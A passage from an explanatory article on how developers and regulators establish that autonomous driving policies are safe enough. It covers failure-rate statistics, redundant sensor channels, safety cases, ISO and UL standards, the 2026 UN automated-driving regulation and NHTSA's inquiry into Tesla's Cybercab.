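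How quickly developers can renew their evidence depends on how rare the event is. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day at 15 mph covers 600,000 miles a day. That could be enough to show within a week or two that a new version injures fewer people than human drivers do. Showing the same for deaths would take about 15 months, by which time the developer will have replaced the version several times. Developers therefore have to infer the death rate from injuries and near misses, which works only if the new version has not changed the ratio of deaths to those events. A policy that becomes slightly smoother in city traffic but starts to drive into floods would change that ratio.

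After a change of sensors, most of the evidence about an end-to-end policy's failure rate also has to be collected again, because the policy receives different inputs and needs retraining. With a modular system, engineers can run the new perception module beside the old one and compare object lists. Sensor changes can be large, as when Waymo went from 29 cameras on its fifth-generation cars to 13 on its sixth.

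### Validating two channels separately

Redundancy could avoid the need to drive these distances. Mobileye validates perception separately from driving decisions, because a missed car is unambiguously an error. It tests its camera channel and its radar-lidar channel separately on recordings, then multiplies their probabilities of missing a critical object to estimate how likely both are to miss it.

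Suppose the target is one dangerous perception failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing the whole system would take about 3 billion failure-free hours. But if the two channels fail independently, each can fail as often as once in about 32,000 hours, because 1/32,000 squared is about one in a billion. Roughly 95,000 failure-free hours are enough to show that. The 2017 paper likewise claims that about 100,000 hours of recordings would do. This reduces the testing by a factor of about 30,000, but only if the channels do fail independently.

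The exact formula for two channels A and B is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

Testing the channels separately measures B's average failure rate, which is a different quantity from the last term. If the two channels always fail together, 95,000 failure-free hours for each show only that the pair fails less than once in 32,000 hours. Even if only 1% of A's failures also disable B, the pair's failure rate is about 300 times its target.

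Engineers could try to measure the last term directly by collecting cases in which the camera channel failed and counting how often the radar-lidar channel failed too. To show that this happens less than once in 32,000 camera failures, they would need about 95,000 camera failures with no joint failure among them. The camera channel fails once in 32,000 hours, so collecting that many would take about 3 billion hours (95,000 × 32,000), no less than testing the whole system directly. Evidence of independence therefore has to come from sources other than mileage, such as the physics of the sensors and an inspection of the power supplies. Engineers can also cause camera failures artificially by blanking the images, but that leaves out causes, such as fog, that would also affect the other channel.

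The failure rates of a single end-to-end policy, measured with one sensor blanked at a time, can't be multiplied to get its failure rate with both sensors working. Suppose an engineer blanks the camera and finds that the policy fails once in 1,000 hours using lidar, then blanks the lidar and finds the same rate using the camera. Multiplying these rates gives one failure in a million hours. But the policy may have learned to follow the lidar whenever lidar data are present and to use the camera only when they are missing. It would then make all the lidar's mistakes even with both sensors working, and so fail once in 1,000 hours. The multiplication is invalid because the two tests measured one network in two unusual conditions rather than two separate channels.

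Recordings do little to show that the failure rate is low enough, because a policy's errors change what it observes next. Two complete policies, each with its own sensors, would count as two channels, but multiplying their failure rates would still require evidence that they fail independently. Independence is doubtful if they trained in the same simulator.

### A channel that may have no faults at all

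Bev Littlewood and John Rushby (2012) found a product that needs a weaker assumption. Their paper, *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, pairs a complex channel A with a simple channel B. Channel B is simple enough that engineers may have built it without any design fault, though nobody can be certain. The two quantities they multiply are:

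- the probability that channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, meaning an occasion when the system has to act
- the probability that channel B contains any fault that could ever make it fail.

Note that the second quantity is not B's failure rate. The argument is short. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail. Channel B can fail only if it contains a fault. So

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B contains a fault) = P(A fails) × P(B contains a fault)

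The last step assumes that A's failures on random demands are unrelated to whether B contains a fault. This is much easier to accept than the assumption that the two channels fail independently. Fog can make both channels fail at the same moment, but it cannot affect whether B contains a fault, since that was determined before B left the factory.

Suppose A is an end-to-end policy that proposes something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, and B is a checker with a 1% chance of containing a fault. Multiplying these figures gives a bound of one dangerous failure in a million hours. Testing A for 30,000 hours without a dangerous proposal is enough to support its figure. No amount of driving can directly supply the figure for B, because it is a degree of confidence based on a proof of the checker's code, a review of its specification and the history of similar software.

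The 1% is the probability that the checker misses some dangerous proposals, perhaps all of them, not the share of dangerous proposals that it misses. Every car in the fleet has the same checker, so if it does miss some, every car could have dangerous failures at a rate of one per 10,000 hours. The average of one per million hours may be a fair basis for deciding to deploy, but the developer has to watch for signs that the checker is missing dangerous proposals.

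An assessor's doubts about the two channels can also be linked. If the same team wrote both specifications and forgot about flooded roads, the policy will be worse than the tests suggest and the checker will contain a fault. Littlewood and Rushby propose estimating the probability of such a shared mistake and adding it to the total, where the other channel cannot reduce it.

For a car, the main difficulty is defining what counts as a fault in the checker. A small program can follow its rules perfectly and still approve a path into a van that the lidar missed in fog. The argument covers that case only if the specification requires the checker to reject any path that it cannot confirm is clear, as the certificates of Chow and colleagues do. Random hardware failures need separate figures because they can stop even a fault-free program from running. A checker can also cause harm by intervening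 when nothing is wrong, a risk that Littlewood and Rushby analyse separately for monitors of this kind.

### A safety case for a policy with a checker

A safety case brings the different kinds of evidence into one argument. It starts from a claim about the whole car, such as that it drives at least as safely as a careful human within its operational design domain, and divides this into smaller claims until each has evidence behind it. For an RL policy with a checker and a backup, the main lines might be:

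| Claim | Evidence it needs | Likely weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives only in conditions it was designed for | Tests of how it detects bad weather, floods and closed roads, and of how it responds | Conditions that nobody listed |
| The policy rarely proposes a dangerous path | Closed-loop simulation, adversarial search, road miles with this version, a review of the reward for loopholes | Events missing from the simulator |
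| After a sensor fault, the car reaches a safe state in time | Fault injection at random moments, with a sample repeated on a real car | Partial faults, such as mud |
| The checker rejects dangerous paths | Proof of its rules, plus its miss rate on occasions when the policy has gone wrong | Sensors or software shared with the policy |
| The backup can stop the car from wherever the policy leaves it | Simulated takeovers from saved scenes, including merges and overtaking | Scenes saved from an older policy |
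| No single event disables all three | Inspection of power, networks and computers, and tests that cut off each one | A shared part that nobody noticed |
| The evidence applies to the version on the road | Repeated tests after every retraining, and counts of rejections in service | Pressure to release quickly |

The claims also have to fit together in numbers. Let r be the rate of dangerous proposals, m the share of them that the checker approves, b the share of takeovers in which the backup fails, and f the rate of needless takeovers. The rate of dangerous failures is then approximately

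r × m + r × b + f × b

The formula does not assume that the parts fail independently, because m is measured on occasions when the policy has already failed, and b on actual takeovers. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous proposal once in 1,000 hours, the checker approves one in 10,000 of these, the backup fails in one takeover in 10,000, and a needless takeover happens once in 100 hours. The three terms are then 0.1, 0.1 and 1 per million hours. Needless takeovers cause most of the danger, so the developer would gain far more by reducing false alarms than by improving the policy. This example uses one value of b for both kinds of takeover, but the backup probably does better after a needless one, because the car is not already in trouble.

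By the same formula, showing that the checker approves fewer than one in 10,000 dangerous proposals requires testing it on 30,000 of them and seeing it reject every one. If the policy makes one dangerous proposal per 1,000 hours of driving, it would need 30 million hours to produce that many. Most will therefore have to come from simulation, and the safety case will also need an argument that dangerous proposals in simulation resemble real ones.

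### What the standards ask for

Under ISO 26262, which deals with equipment faults, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D. At level D, random hardware failures should violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. For software, the standard sets no failure rate and instead requires engineers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A learned policy fits this process badly because nobody can point to the weights that implement "stop for school buses". The usual measures of test coverage are also almost meaningless, since processing a single camera image can execute nearly every line of a network's code. Engineers may split a level D requirement into two level B requirements if the elements are sufficiently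 independent, which suits a policy with a separate checker but not a policy alone.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, so it describes a learned policy's problems much better than a fault-based standard does. Developers look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the known ones, and then gather evidence that few unknown ones remain. Repair is the difficult step, because engineers are supposed to trace the behaviour to a particular weakness and correct it. With an end-to-end policy, they may know only that it drove badly in low sun, and retraining it for low sun can create a new trigger elsewhere.

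ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 and the newest of the four, adapts both of these to machine learning. It calls for safety requirements for the AI component, controls on how developers collect and check data, testing, monitoring in service, and a reasoned argument that the component is safe enough. Its treatment of data suits a perception module with a labelled dataset, but an RL policy produces its own training data as it drives, so developers would have to apply those controls to the simulator, the mix of traffic scenes and the reward instead. A missing reward term can do as much harm as many wrong labels and is harder to find by sampling.

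UL 4600, an American standard whose drafting Koopman led, requires a complete safety case with independent assessment but prescribes little about how to build the car. It lists many topics that the case must address, including machine learning, and calls for developers to track indicators in service that would reveal a false assumption. An end-to-end policy can satisfy the standard's format as well as any other design. But UL 4600 does not set a pass mark, so the outcome depends on how strict the assessor is, and a developer can write something under every heading without having strong evidence for any of it.

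### The UN regulation on automated driving

Regulators have also moved towards safety cases. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to two separate agreements. One is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. The other is a global technical regulation that countries including the United States can write into their own law.

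The UN Regulation is not yet in force. Draft Regulation No. 185 went to the member countries on 30 July 2026 and counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object (United Nations, 2026), so the earliest adoption date is about 30 January 2027. The draft covers cars, buses and trucks, a much wider scope than that of UN Regulation 157, which covers level 3 lane-keeping systems.

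The draft UNECE regulation's central requirement is that an automated driving system be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Manufacturers show this mainly through a safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use. Strict test methods and pass-fail criteria play a smaller part, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

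The rules set no maximum failure rate. A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they define a competent and careful driver, without presuming that any one approach is better. One company could use crash statistics, and another a model of how an attentive driver reacts. This flexibility is sensible for a technology that changes quickly. The rules also do not favour any architecture, so a country could approve a single end-to-end policy if its safety case were convincing. However, two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

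Two gaps in the rules affect learned policies. A status report of May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, leaves "system updates and thresholds" to later work, so how much a manufacturer must prove again after retraining is still unsettled. In October the European Commission also proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which looks necessary after the San Francisco power cut. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

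### Self-certification and the Cybercab

In the United States, NHTSA sets the federal safety standards, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them, and the agency investigates if something appears wrong. No federal standard sets a maximum failure rate for driving software, and a company can sell a driverless car without showing the agency a safety case.

Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, tests the limits of this system. After certifying that the car complied with federal safety standards, Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 1,000 vehicles the same day. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the agency will examine the data behind the certificate and how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable.

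The Cybercab's clearest conflict with federal safety standards is over its brakes. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) quotes the rule that a foot control must activate them, and the Cybercab has no such control. A week after the launch, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath, including one about whether it had fitted temporary controls for the certification tests. Tesla replied by the extended deadline of 30 October and marked the entire response confidential.

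Amazon's Zoox tried the same route in 2022 but backed down after a standoff of about two years, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). It now operates under an exemption limited to 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla won't face that limit if its certificate stands.

NHTSA has not said that the Cybercab fails any standard. Its inquiry is about whether the car needs a brake pedal and mirrors, so a ruling for Tesla would not show that the driving system is safe. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports that the only substantial document Tesla has left public in the inquiry is a 30-page guide for emergency crews. The guide lists moderate fog among the conditions in which the car can operate, but gives no evidence that its cameras work well enough in it. Under the UN rules, Tesla would have to present its safety case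 to an approval authority before selling the car, though the public might not see that document either.
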